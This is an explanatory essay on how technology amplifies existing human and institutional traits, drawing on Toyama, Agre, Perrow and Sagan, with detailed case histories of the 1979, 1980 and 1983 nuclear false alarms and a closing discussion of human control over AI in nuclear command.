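# How powerful technology amplifies human ambitions and flaws, and how the amplified traits combine into failures nobody predicted

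## The claim and its terms

In the study of technology and society, amplification means that a technology multiplies the effect of an intention, ability or weakness that people or institutions already have. A telephone lets a sociable person keep up with more friends and lets a swindler reach more victims, but it supplies neither the friendliness nor the dishonesty. Scholars of the internet and of international development developed this idea into a theory between the late 1990s and 2011. Separately, the sociologist Charles Perrow had been studying how small failures in a closely connected system combine into a large one, starting with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania.

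The two bodies of work combine into a two-step argument. First, technology magnifies tendencies that people and institutions already have. Second, in a tightly connected system, these magnified tendencies interact and produce failures that no one planned for. The cases that test this argument range from the nuclear warning systems of the Cold War to the AI agents of 2026 (AI systems that take many actions in pursuit of a goal, using tools such as a browser or a command line). Some writers extend the argument to failure on the scale of a civilisation.

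Stated loosely, the argument is almost impossible to refute, since after any disaster someone can find a human weakness, a machine and a surprise. A stricter version needs a word for the starting material. A trait, in what follows, is an existing human or institutional tendency, such as ambition, fear, haste, vanity or suspicion. The argument then runs:

1. People and institutions have certain traits before a given technology arrives.
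2. The technology multiplies the effects of some of these traits, and some more than others.
3. Where the parts of a system affect one another in unplanned ways and without slack, one amplified trait alters the conditions under which others operate.
4. Designers, managers and regulators mostly examine the parts one at a time.

Conclusion: such systems sometimes fail in ways that nobody planned and that no test of a single part would have revealed.

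Any of these premises can turn out false in a particular case. There may be no evidence that the trait existed before the technology. The technology may have introduced something new instead of amplifying something old. Two amplified traits may each have caused damage without interacting, which would make them two ordinary failures rather than a combined one. Or somebody may have tested the whole system, seen the problem and launched anyway. The conclusion is also weaker than it could be, because it is qualified by "sometimes". Perrow held that such accidents are inevitable in certain systems, and the history of nuclear warning systems is directly relevant to his claim.

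### Multiplying and adding

In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), a paper on projects that bring computers and phones to poor communities, Toyama argues that technology multiplies human capacity in the direction of human intent. On this view, no amount of equipment helps where capacity is close to zero, and equipment makes matters worse where the intent is bad, as with corrupt officials. Toyama opposes what he calls additive theories, which hold that a technology brings the same benefit or harm wherever it is used.

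Suppose one village has a capacity of 2 and another a capacity of 10. A technology that adds 5 to each raises them to 7 and 15. The gap stays at 8, and the weaker village goes from a fifth of the stronger one's capacity to nearly half. A technology that multiplies each by 3 raises them to 6 and 30. Both villages are better off, but the weaker one still has only a fifth of the stronger one's capacity, and the gap has grown from 8 to 24. This is why Toyama expects the spread of technology to widen inequalities even when everybody gains.

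Toyama names three mechanisms, the simplest of which is a difference in access. Technology costs money to buy, run, repair and replace, so richer people have more of it. Producers widen the gap by designing for customers who can pay. He notes that Africa has an estimated 2,000 languages or more, and that almost all the software used there is in European ones. People do not buy products that do not suit them, so producers continue to design for other customers. This is a feedback loop, in which an effect strengthens or weakens its own cause.

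Toyama thinks the most important mechanism is a difference in people's capacity, which free equipment would not remove. He asks the reader to imagine an academic researcher and a very poor farmer from a remote village, each with 24 hours to raise as much money as possible for a charity of their choice. Each gets only a computer with an internet connection. Even with identical equipment, the researcher would raise far more, thanks to education, social ties, self-confidence and practice in organising.

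The thought experiment shows that equal equipment does not produce equal results. It does not quite show multiplication, because the researcher started with more and would also win under the additive theory. Testing which theory is right requires comparing the same contest without computers. In a day on foot, each contestant could ask a few dozen neighbours and passers-by, and the researcher would probably raise a little more. With the internet, the researcher can write to several hundred salaried acquaintances, while the farmer's acquaintances are mostly poor and offline. If that is right, the computer widened the gap, which would have stayed the same under the additive theory.

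Finally, people differ in motivation, or what they want to do with a machine. Surveys of villages with a shared computer found that young men were the main users and that they mostly played games, watched films and viewed adult content, while language lessons and accounting tutorials went unused. Toyama does not moralise about this. He points out that well-paid office workers do not spend their evenings on career advice either, and that people commonly choose a pleasure now over a gain later. He adds that motivation depends on upbringing, and that people learn not to try when their efforts have never made much difference to their lives.

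Toyama's main evidence comes from telecentres, which are internet cafés that governments, charities or companies set up in poor areas to speed up development. Enthusiasts in India called for one in each of the country's 640,000 villages, and one paper suggested that they could double rural incomes. Some centres did help people, including a farmer who saved his okra crop after a video call with a university expert. But most could not cover running costs of roughly $100 a month, and many closed within months or a few years. The best predictor of survival was a capable, motivated person with a stake in the place. Toyama concedes that the research on telecentres is limited in rigour and scale, and an energetic manager helps any small business, so the finding supports his theory but doesn't rule out other explanations. Mark Warschauer's studies of schools, which Toyama also draws on, are a better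 test because similar computers went into different schools. The computers improved teaching in well-run schools and had no effect, or a negative one, in schools that were struggling with the basics.

### How amplified forces change an institution

Toyama ends his paper with questions for later research, including how the amplified forces ultimately interact. He had built on an older paper, Agre's *Real-Time Politics* (2002), that went some way towards answering this question. Agre set out an "amplification model" of the internet's role in politics, in which the internet does nothing by itself. It amplifies existing forces, and those amplified forces "might change something".

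The last phrase connects the argument's two steps, and it depends on what Agre means by a force. Institutions such as parties, newspapers and courts give people roles, goals and habitual strategies, and people use a new tool to pursue the goals they already had. A force is the combined effect of many people acting in these organised ways, and a tool that makes the actions easier or faster strengthens the force. The internet amplifies hundreds of forces at once, to different degrees, and many of them oppose one another. Agre describes an institution as a settled accommodation between groups that partly cooperate and partly compete. Amplification only increases what people were already doing, but if one group's efforts grow much faster than another's, the accommodation may become untenable, and the institution may then break up, rearrange itself or lose its functions to a rival.

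Agre contrasts this with a view he calls the reinforcement model, in which new technology leaves the distribution of power unchanged. In a large 1982 study of American local governments, James Danziger, William Dutton, Rob Kling and Kenneth Kraemer found that political contests shaped how officials set up their computers, and that the computers in turn preserved the existing distribution of power. Agre does not dispute the finding, but he thinks "nothing changed" is too coarse a conclusion because it hides shifts inside the system whose consequences may take longer to appear.

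One of Agre's examples illustrates the whole argument. Candidates have always tried to assemble a coalition just large enough to win. Cheaper opinion research lets both sides do so more precisely, which pushes elections towards narrow margins. By Agre's account, the margin in the American presidential election of 2000 was so narrow that the error rate of antiquated voting machines, tolerable when margins were wide, set off a political crisis. He also describes an opposite effect, in which the same research methods help parties draw district boundaries that produce safe seats and fewer close contests. Agre mostly asserts these effects rather than measuring them, and a single close election could be chance. Still, the example shows that the outcome depends on the conditions in which a trait is amplified as well as on the trait itself.

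### Complexity, coupling and system accidents

Perrow used the term "interactive complexity" for the potential of a system's parts to affect one another in ways that are unplanned and hard to see. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, causing part of the core to melt. Engineers had installed the piece as an extra safety feature, and nobody had planned for the possibility that it could block the coolant.

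Tight coupling means there is no slack between parts, so a change in one quickly or unavoidably changes others. Designers of air traffic control deliberately keep it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors with limited, controlled handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it matters. A system can be complex without being tightly coupled. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by the American government's health research agency, suggests that many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

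People can also become more tightly coupled without any machinery that could break. Agre's example is the common law, in which appeal courts look for patterns in decisions that lower courts have reached more or less independently. Before legal databases, isolation kept both good practices and delusions from spreading. The databases let every lawyer follow every other lawyer's arguments, so a pattern across many judgments may reflect one fashionable idea that everybody copied.

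A system accident, or normal accident, is Perrow's term for an accident caused by the unexpected interaction of several failures. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of his 1984 book, distinguishes it from an ordinary component failure by whether the designers had anticipated the interaction. Each failure may be trivial and may even have a backup, and the cause of the accident is the structure of the system. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) limited the term to accidents in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the failures combine anyway. He therefore excluded the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he attributed to bad management, with complexity and coupling only contributing.

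The category is also too narrow for the argument because, as Dulac and colleagues point out, accidents can happen when every component works as designed but the components interact unsafely. For example, an opinion poll that measures opinion accurately is working as designed. The broader term is emergent failure, which means a failure that arises from how the parts interact and cannot be found by testing each part alone. It includes every system accident, as well as failures in which nothing is broken.

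A proxy measure is a quantity that is easy to count, such as clicks or a test score, used in place of the actual goal. Toyama describes one in development work, where enthusiasts equate the spread of a technology with progress. Buying 100,000 computers is far easier than educating 100,000 children, and a funder can count computers. Proxy measures help determine which traits a technology multiplies. If a company rewards whatever raises clicks, any trait that makes people click will grow, including traits nobody at the company meant to encourage.

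### An illustration with two traits

A small calculation shows how two modest tendencies can produce a large joint effect. It is an illustration with invented numbers and describes no real case. Take a newspaper whose editors are hasty and whose readers are suspicious of officials. Haste feeds on itself, since hurried rivals make editors hurry more, and suspicion feeds on itself when suspicious readers talk to one another. Each trait starts at a size b. In every round, half of a trait's current level comes back and adds to the starting size, which is what it means to say that the feedback has a gain of 0.5. Left alone, a trait settles where its level x satisfies

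x = b + 0.5x, so x = 2b.

Now let each trait also feed the other. Hurried stories contain errors, which make readers more suspicious, and suspicious readers reward whoever publishes an accusation first, which makes editors hastier. Call the gain of this cross-link c. Because the two traits are symmetrical, both settle at the same level:

x = b + 0.5x + cx, so x = b/(0.5 − c).

| Cross-link c | Level after one round, starting from b | Final level |
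|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5b | 2b |
| 0.3 | 1.8b | 5b |
| 0.45 | 1.95b | 20b |
| 0.5 | 2b | no limit |

A researcher who studied the editors while holding the readers constant would find a trait that doubles and then stops. A second researcher, studying only the readers, would find the same. Both findings would be correct, but neither researcher would learn anything about c, which determines whether the final level is 5b or 20b. Watching the whole system for a short time doesn't help much either. After one round, the system heading for 5b is at 1.8b and the one heading for 20b is at 1.95b, a difference that would be easy to miss.

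The formula also implies that, where coupling is strong, loosening the links between the parts can reduce the final level more than improving the people. At c = 0.45, halving the starting size of both traits lowers the final level from 20b to 10b, where b is the original starting size. Cutting the cross-link by a third, to 0.3, lowers it to 5b without changing the starting traits.

The result is still predictable, because anyone who knows c can calculate the final level with simple arithmetic. But c has to be known more exactly as it approaches 0.5. An estimate of 0.45 gives a final level of 20b, while a true value of 0.47 gives about 33b. At 0.5 and beyond, the formula has the traits growing without limit, but in real life they rise only until something outside the formula stops them, such as readers giving up on the newspaper.

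### What "unpredicted" can mean

The claim that nobody predicted an emergent failure needs care if the failure was predictable in principle. In his 1936 essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton listed five causes of such consequences: ignorance; error; the "imperious immediacy of interest", where people want the intended result so badly that they do not consider other effects; basic values, where people feel bound to act whatever follows; and predictions that alter the behaviour they describe. These causes help to separate three situations that the word "unpredicted" can cover, although Merton did not sort failures by who had foreseen them.

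Some failures were foreseen by some people but ignored by others, usually because the others were focused on immediate results. Basic values can have the same effect. In Perrow's account of the 2008 financial crisis, warnings came from risk assessors inside the banks, government agencies, the investor Warren Buffett and thousands of articles, but firms were making too much money to listen. The company operating the Fukushima plant also eventually admitted that it had known of the earthquake and tsunami danger.

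Other failures were foreseeable, but nobody examined the possibility. Merton's category of error belongs here, especially the habit of assuming that what worked last time will work again. Part of his category of ignorance also belongs here, because people often act without information they could have obtained with more time or money.

The rest could not have been foreseen with the knowledge of the time. Agre gives a reason to think that such cases exist. When an institution has been stable for decades, the forces that hold it in place are hard to see, and they may become evident only once the balance starts to shift. But calling a failure unforeseeable should require strong justification, because people can often foresee the kind of failure without foreseeing its details. Dulac and colleagues observe that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship might sink.

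Merton's remaining cause, the prediction that alters behaviour, distorts the evidence. When people heed a warning and prevent a failure, there is no disaster to study and the warning looks mistaken. Collections of disasters therefore overstate how often warnings go unheeded. Out of thousands of warnings, some will also resemble whatever happened, and the people who gave them will look prescient in hindsight, so it matters exactly what they foresaw. An economist who said in 2005 that bankers were greedy had identified a trait, but predicting the emergent failure would have meant saying how that greed would combine with the structure of the banking system.

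### Whether technology only amplifies

The main objection to the argument's first step is that technologies also favour some uses over others and create desires that nobody had before. If so, the causes of a failure may lie partly in the technology itself, and looking only for traits people already had will miss them. The classic source is *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), an essay in which the political theorist Langdon Winner accepted that social forces shape technology but argued that this account is incomplete.

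Winner's best-known example is the roughly two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Following Robert Caro's biography of the official Robert Moses, he argues that Moses had them built low to keep out twelve-foot buses, and with them the poor and black New Yorkers who relied on public transport. The bridges would still limit who could reach the beach generations after Moses.

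That story rests on one biographer's account of one man's motives. Winner's example of the tomato harvester makes the point without relying on bad motives, because as far as he knew, nobody planned the outcome. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picked a row in a single pass and cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. It cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had disappeared.

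Langdon Winner's strongest claim is about what he calls inherently political technologies. He argues that an atomic bomb is so dangerous that any state that owns one, democratic or not, must keep it under a rigid, centralised chain of command.

The amplification theorists' arguments can be combined into a reply. Toyama counts producers' intentions among the things that technology amplifies, so the bridges would amplify their builder's prejudice, whatever the drivers who used them intended. The harvester can similarly be explained as amplifying an institutional trait that existed before it. Winner partly does this himself when he traces the machine to a long-standing tendency of American agricultural research to serve large farms. Agre adds that commercial pressure pushes software makers towards general functions that suit many kinds of institution, which leaves designers less power to dictate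 how software is used than a bridge-builder has over a bridge. This point is probably weaker where a single company sets one rule for what every user sees.

The reply is weaker for the atomic bomb. States had armies and chains of command before 1945, but Winner argues that the bomb's destructive power makes strict control necessary, whatever the regime was like before. That requirement seems to come from the technology itself.

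Winner says little about new desires beyond a phrase about human ends adapting to technical means. Toyama's own material includes a sharper case, a rickshaw puller on a dollar a day who pays a phone company to change his ring tone. Nobody wanted a ring tone before there were phones. An amplification theorist can answer that the man's wish for novelty or display is ancient and that the phone gave it an outlet. But any new desire can be redescribed as an old one if the old one is vague enough, and then the theory rules nothing out.

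The strong claim, that technology only amplifies, is probably false, and Toyama leaves open whether the notion of amplification needs adjusting. The argument requires only that a technology multiplied existing traits and that the results interacted, even if the technology also contributed something of its own. A trait should count only if there is evidence of it from before the technology arrived or from places the technology had not reached, and only if its description is narrow enough that the trait could have been absent. A particular institution's documented habit of disbelieving a particular group of people would qualify, but "human greed" is too broad.

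### Four questions for every case

With that restriction in place, every case faces the same four questions:

1. Which trait was there before the technology, and what is the evidence for it?
2. What multiplied the trait: speed, reach, lower cost, a proxy measure or something else?
3. What did the amplified trait interact with? This may be another amplified trait, or an old arrangement that had worked well enough until then, like the voting machines of 2000.
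4. Who, if anyone, had foreseen the result, and had they foreseen the combination or only one of its ingredients?

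## Nuclear warning systems and the fear of surprise attack

Military planners feared surprise attack long before they had missiles. In 1941, Germany invaded the Soviet Union and Japan bombed Pearl Harbor less than six months apart, and both attacks caught the defenders unprepared. The armed forces that later built nuclear arsenals remembered both attacks. Their fear took the specific form of an institutional assumption that the enemy would strike first and without warning.

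Missiles amplified the effects of this assumption by reducing the time available to respond. A bomber needs hours to reach another continent. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), US senators Hart and Goldwater put the flight time of an intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes and that of a submarine-launched missile at less. They added that submarine-launched missiles could destroy much of the country's warning and command network, so its operators had to make full use of the few minutes before impact. Robert Gates, a White House official of the period and later defence secretary, recalled that the president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. His account appears in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

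Automated warning systems restored some of the lost time. In the early 1960s radars gave the United States about 15 minutes' notice, and satellites that detect the heat of a rocket later raised this to between 25 and 30. From 1972 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command inside a Colorado mountain, linked the sensors into one network. But sensors also react to things other than missiles. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of an attack.

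Hart and Goldwater counted 78 formal conferences in 1979 about detections that might have threatened North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980. None of the detections was an attack. An officer who dismissed all 147 without looking would have been right every time, but nobody could safely adopt that rule.

The procedure for assessing a warning had three escalating stages. Duty officers at four command posts first compared their data in a "missile display conference". If doubt remained, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers and started precautions such as readying airborne command posts. The last stage, a "missile attack conference", would have included the president, and nobody had ever called one. The main safeguard was that satellites and radars detect different physical things, so a real attack should show up on both.

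Officers could assess a missile warning quickly. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) describes a Soviet training launch whose possible paths included Alaska and the tip of Oregon. Officers ended the threat assessment conference after five minutes, once they knew the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

### Test data on live screens, November 1979

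On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive, staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data crossed into the live display. NORAD's commander could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, and nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The Union of Concerned Scientists repeats the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the Archive calls this a distortion.

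Ten fighters took off. Bomber crews boarded their planes, missile crews went on the highest alert, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The alarm ended after six minutes because the satellites had confirmed no launches. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very likely false.

Gates also described how William Odom, a military aide, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 incoming missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches, which stopped the escalation. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

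NORAD had seen the danger of testing on a live machine and had asked for a separate computer, but was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, it received the money for a new test facility, which cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress.

The military's reluctance to report failures then made matters worse by giving the Soviet Union a new reason for suspicion. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) records that officials told the press the alert had been too minor to bring to top leaders' attention. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and he was especially worried by the press reports that America's leaders had not known about it. Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable".

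### A faulty chip, June 1980

The next failure came from a feature intended to make the network more dependable. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts so they could check that the lines were open. The messages had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in the space for the number of missiles. In the early summer of 1980, a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its own screens looked normal.

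A brief warning sign came on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and another command post's showed 9,000. Pavel Podvig, who reconstructed the events for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023), thinks officers dismissed it as a rare random fault, although NORAD began a technical investigation. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that equipment errors of this kind happened perhaps two or three times a year, but this was only an estimate because nobody had kept records of them until June.

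At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. According to the senators, SAC called NORAD and was told that no sensor had detected anything. SAC's duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed by 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already hit the United States.

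Within minutes, every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. Air Force staff gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts were receiving different numbers.

Even so, at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. The senators said this was meant to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the higher-level conference triggered further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, although NORAD had judged the warning false some ten minutes earlier. Podvig finds the senators' explanation far too generous and asks why the officers did not stop sooner. If the senators were right, this was itself a small emergent failure, because an officer followed a procedure to calm things down and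 it caused an aircraft to take off.

Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and the false missiles reappeared. SAC sent its crews to their planes again. This time the conference ended within four minutes of the first false display, but SAC kept its alert going for another 13 minutes.

Podvig attributes this behaviour to the fear of surprise attack. Planners who assume that the Soviet Union may attack at any minute write their procedures accordingly, and the assumption also affects the judgement of the people who follow those procedures. SAC had a separate display of submarine launches, fed directly by the sensors, and it showed nothing. But SAC's standing instructions were to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, so the false warning on one screen was enough to trigger the alert. In their inquiry, the senators showed the same habit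 of mind, worrying that an enemy might one day send stray data through the system to cause confusion before a real attack.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" because people caught the machine's error and took no irreversible steps. That is a fair description of the two alarms, but it is less reassuring about future ones, because this fault was easy to spot. If the chip had sent the same plausible numbers to every command post, two of the three reasons to doubt the alarms would have disappeared, leaving only the sensors.

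Defence secretary Harold Brown told Carter that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". In another passage quoted by the National Security Archive, he told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious". Officials told the public about the 46-cent chip, which NORAD could not make fail again in later tests. GAO put more blame on software that did not check outgoing messages properly. In 1985 GAO reported that the false events had not stopped, and it found no evidence that Congress was receiving the progress reports GAO had recommended.

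The armed services' ambition is harder to trace. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff told NORAD to use standard military computers, which GAO found inadequate for NORAD's work. NORAD's commander asked three times, without success, for the development programme to be managed near his headquarters. GAO recommended changes in 1978, but the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first of these alarms. This looks like rival commands protecting their own authority, although GAO called it fragmented management. Hart and Goldwater found the divided responsibilities disturbing but saw no evidence that they had contributed to the June alarms. On the available evidence, ambition weakened the system in general, while fear and the habit of playing down failures affected what happened during and after the alarms.

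After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American bombers going on alert and put their own forces on alert, setting off a chain reaction. A defence official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union had worsened by 1983. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, nuclear strategy expert Bruce Blair described a Soviet system "geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly to it". The Soviet Union had just added satellites to its warning network, hoping to get about 30 minutes' warning of an attack instead of about 15.

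Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a siren sounded in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. The warning system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that a satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds above a missile field in Montana. They present this as a reconstruction, not an established fact.

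If this explanation is right, no part of the warning system had broken. The designers knew that reflected sunlight could swamp the sensors, so they had the satellites view the missile fields at a grazing angle, through more of the atmosphere, which absorbs the light. Near the equinox, however, the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight into the sensors, and high clouds lay above most of the air that would have absorbed it. The designers apparently hadn't foreseen this combination. The next year the Soviet Union seems to have added a satellite that watched from a different angle.

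Petrov judged the alarm false and took no action, mainly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. His reasoning about the number of missiles worked because the fault happened to show an attack too small to make military sense. It would have failed in Colorado, where the false alarm showed thousands of missiles.

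Petrov later believed that investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat because blaming him was easier than admitting that flawed hardware had been rushed into service. This is his own account, but it is consistent with a similar reluctance to admit flaws on the American side.

The evidence does not show that Petrov saved the world, as is popularly claimed. Podvig told Business Insider that Petrov had acted bravely but that it was entirely unclear whether he had prevented a war, since his satellites were only one of several layers of warning. The General Staff may have received the alarm automatically, and it is unknown how its officers would have reacted if Petrov had endorsed the warning.

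### Sagan's hard test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory against its main rival, using American nuclear weapons as the case. The rival school studied what it called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work for long periods with few accidents. It credited their record to leaders who put safety first, to backups, to a disciplined culture and to learning from mistakes.

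Nuclear weapons looked like the best case for high reliability theory. The stakes were extremely high, money was plentiful, the staff lived under military discipline, and no accidental nuclear war had ever happened. If Sagan found serious failures even there, they would strongly support Perrow's theory.

On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for war instead, and pilots headed for the runway in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove out with his lights flashing to stop them.

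The military had hurriedly turned a radar in New Jersey towards Cuba, and on 28 October 1962 its operators reported a missile heading for Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack just as a real satellite came over the horizon. NORAD learned that the report was false when the predicted impact time passed without an explosion. Seventeen years later, test data reached NORAD's live screens.

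Sagan concluded that the high-reliability school had misjudged how such organisations behave. Safety competed with readiness for war. The additional radar and the sabotage alarm were protective measures, but both produced false warnings. Units had reasons to hide errors, so the organisation learned little from them. Sagan interpreted the alarms of 1979 and 1980 in the same way. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of their organisations and persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. He also argued that a false alarm could have had a worse outcome if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

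Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call Sagan's collection masterful but point out that it can be read as evidence either that the United States was lucky or that its defences held up well. The evidence on learning is less ambiguous. A test tape caused a false warning in 1962, yet NORAD was still testing on live computers in 1979.

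### Whether accidents are inevitable

Perrow made a stronger claim than is needed to explain Sagan's cases. He held that systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. Backups do not solve the problem, because they add complexity and encourage people to take risks. Perrow argued that societies should not build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic.

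Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other members of the high-reliability school replied with examples such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They thought that experienced staff can keep a dangerous system safe if they pay attention to small problems and are allowed to break a foolish rule in an emergency. Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not.

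Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation passes the school's test of high reliability, since one can imagine a disaster in any second of the working day. Carriers also have a relatively high accident rate in landings. More seriously, most of the school's examples are neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Its own researchers wrote that the staff had nearly full technical knowledge of their operations. In peacetime a carrier can also usually delay or divert an aircraft, but war removes that slack. The critics cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner, as evidence of how combat affects reliable organisations. A nuclear warning centre resembles the cruiser more than it does a peacetime carrier.

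The same critics think Perrow gave up too early, because the only remedy he considered was backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts. Leveson's alternative is to start with the event that must not happen and look for what in the design could allow it, rather than concentrate on the reliability of each part.

Two changes made after June 1980 illustrate the point better than any example the critics give, and neither required another backup computer. NORAD removed the space for the number of missiles from its line-checking messages, so a faulty chip could no longer turn a test message into a false report of an attack. SAC told its duty officer that under most conditions he should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor readings before alerting the bombers, which made the response to a warning slightly less automatic.

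Such repairs have limits, because a better message format doesn't lengthen a missile's flight. The National Security Archive notes that a false warning is more dangerous when missiles are ready for almost instant launch, which is one of the arguments for taking America's Minuteman missiles off high alert. Doing so would loosen the system in Leveson's sense, but the fear of surprise attack is also the main reason for keeping the missiles ready, so the obstacle is as much political as technical.

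Leveson and colleagues also question Perrow's evidence. He placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone systems, yet airlines have a very low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He put manufacturing in the safest group, although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he may have judged an industry's complexity partly from a rough idea of its accident record, which would make the argument circular.

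Others doubt that the theory can be tested at all. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, argue that a long period without an accident never rules one out tomorrow, and that an analyst can draw a system's boundaries so that a given event does or does not count. The computer date problem of 2000 shows the difficulty. According to a review of the book's second edition, Perrow expected breakdowns to support his argument, while a quiet New Year would mean that systems were less connected than he had thought or, more likely, that the preparations had worked.

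Silvast and Kelman still want designers to learn the theory, and a weaker form of it can withstand the objection. Researchers can test whether complexity and tight coupling raise the accident rate, other things being equal, as long as they measure complexity and coupling from the design before they look at the accidents. They cannot test in the same way whether accidents are inevitable.

### What the absence of an accidental nuclear war proves

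The past 65 years without an accidental nuclear war are evidence about the risk, and simple arithmetic shows how strong that evidence is. If the yearly chance of such a war were a constant p, which is unrealistic, the chance of avoiding one for 65 years would be (1 − p)^65.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 65 years without a war | Chance of a war in the next 65 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 96% |
| 1% | 52% | 48% |
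| 0.1% | 94% | 6% |

The peaceful record makes a yearly risk of 5 per cent hard to believe, but it is weak evidence for choosing between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Someone who initially thought those two equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 64 per cent. That shift is modest given how much the two risks differ over the next 65 years, when the higher one implies an almost even chance of war and the lower one a 6 per cent chance.

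The real risk was also uneven. It probably rose sharply in a few weeks, such as those of October 1962, so decades of calm are little evidence of how the warning systems would perform in the next crisis. The near-misses are better evidence because each one shows which safeguard held and what it depended on. In all three of the later alarms, people disbelieved the warning partly because other sensors had not confirmed it. This is a reason to keep the sensors independent of one another, and it applies to any new technology that merges their data into a single assessment.

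### AI in nuclear command

Automation in nuclear command is much older than today's AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union, fearing a first strike, developed Perimeter, a system for retaliating with fewer people after an attack had killed the country's leaders. If contact with them failed and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the missiles.

Several nuclear powers have since promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements that don't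 provide for inspections. The American commitment also covers the information that reaches a president, while the statement with China covers only the decision itself.

Podvig doubts that keeping a human in the loop guarantees much, because people already base their decisions on what computers have processed. In June 1980, officers gave great weight to a screen of random numbers even though their sensors showed nothing. Podvig asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system. Calling NORAD might not have helped, since NORAD might not have known how the system reached its result. A well-written assessment can also be wrong without looking absurd, whereas duty officers in 1980 could see that 220 missiles had not already struck the United States.

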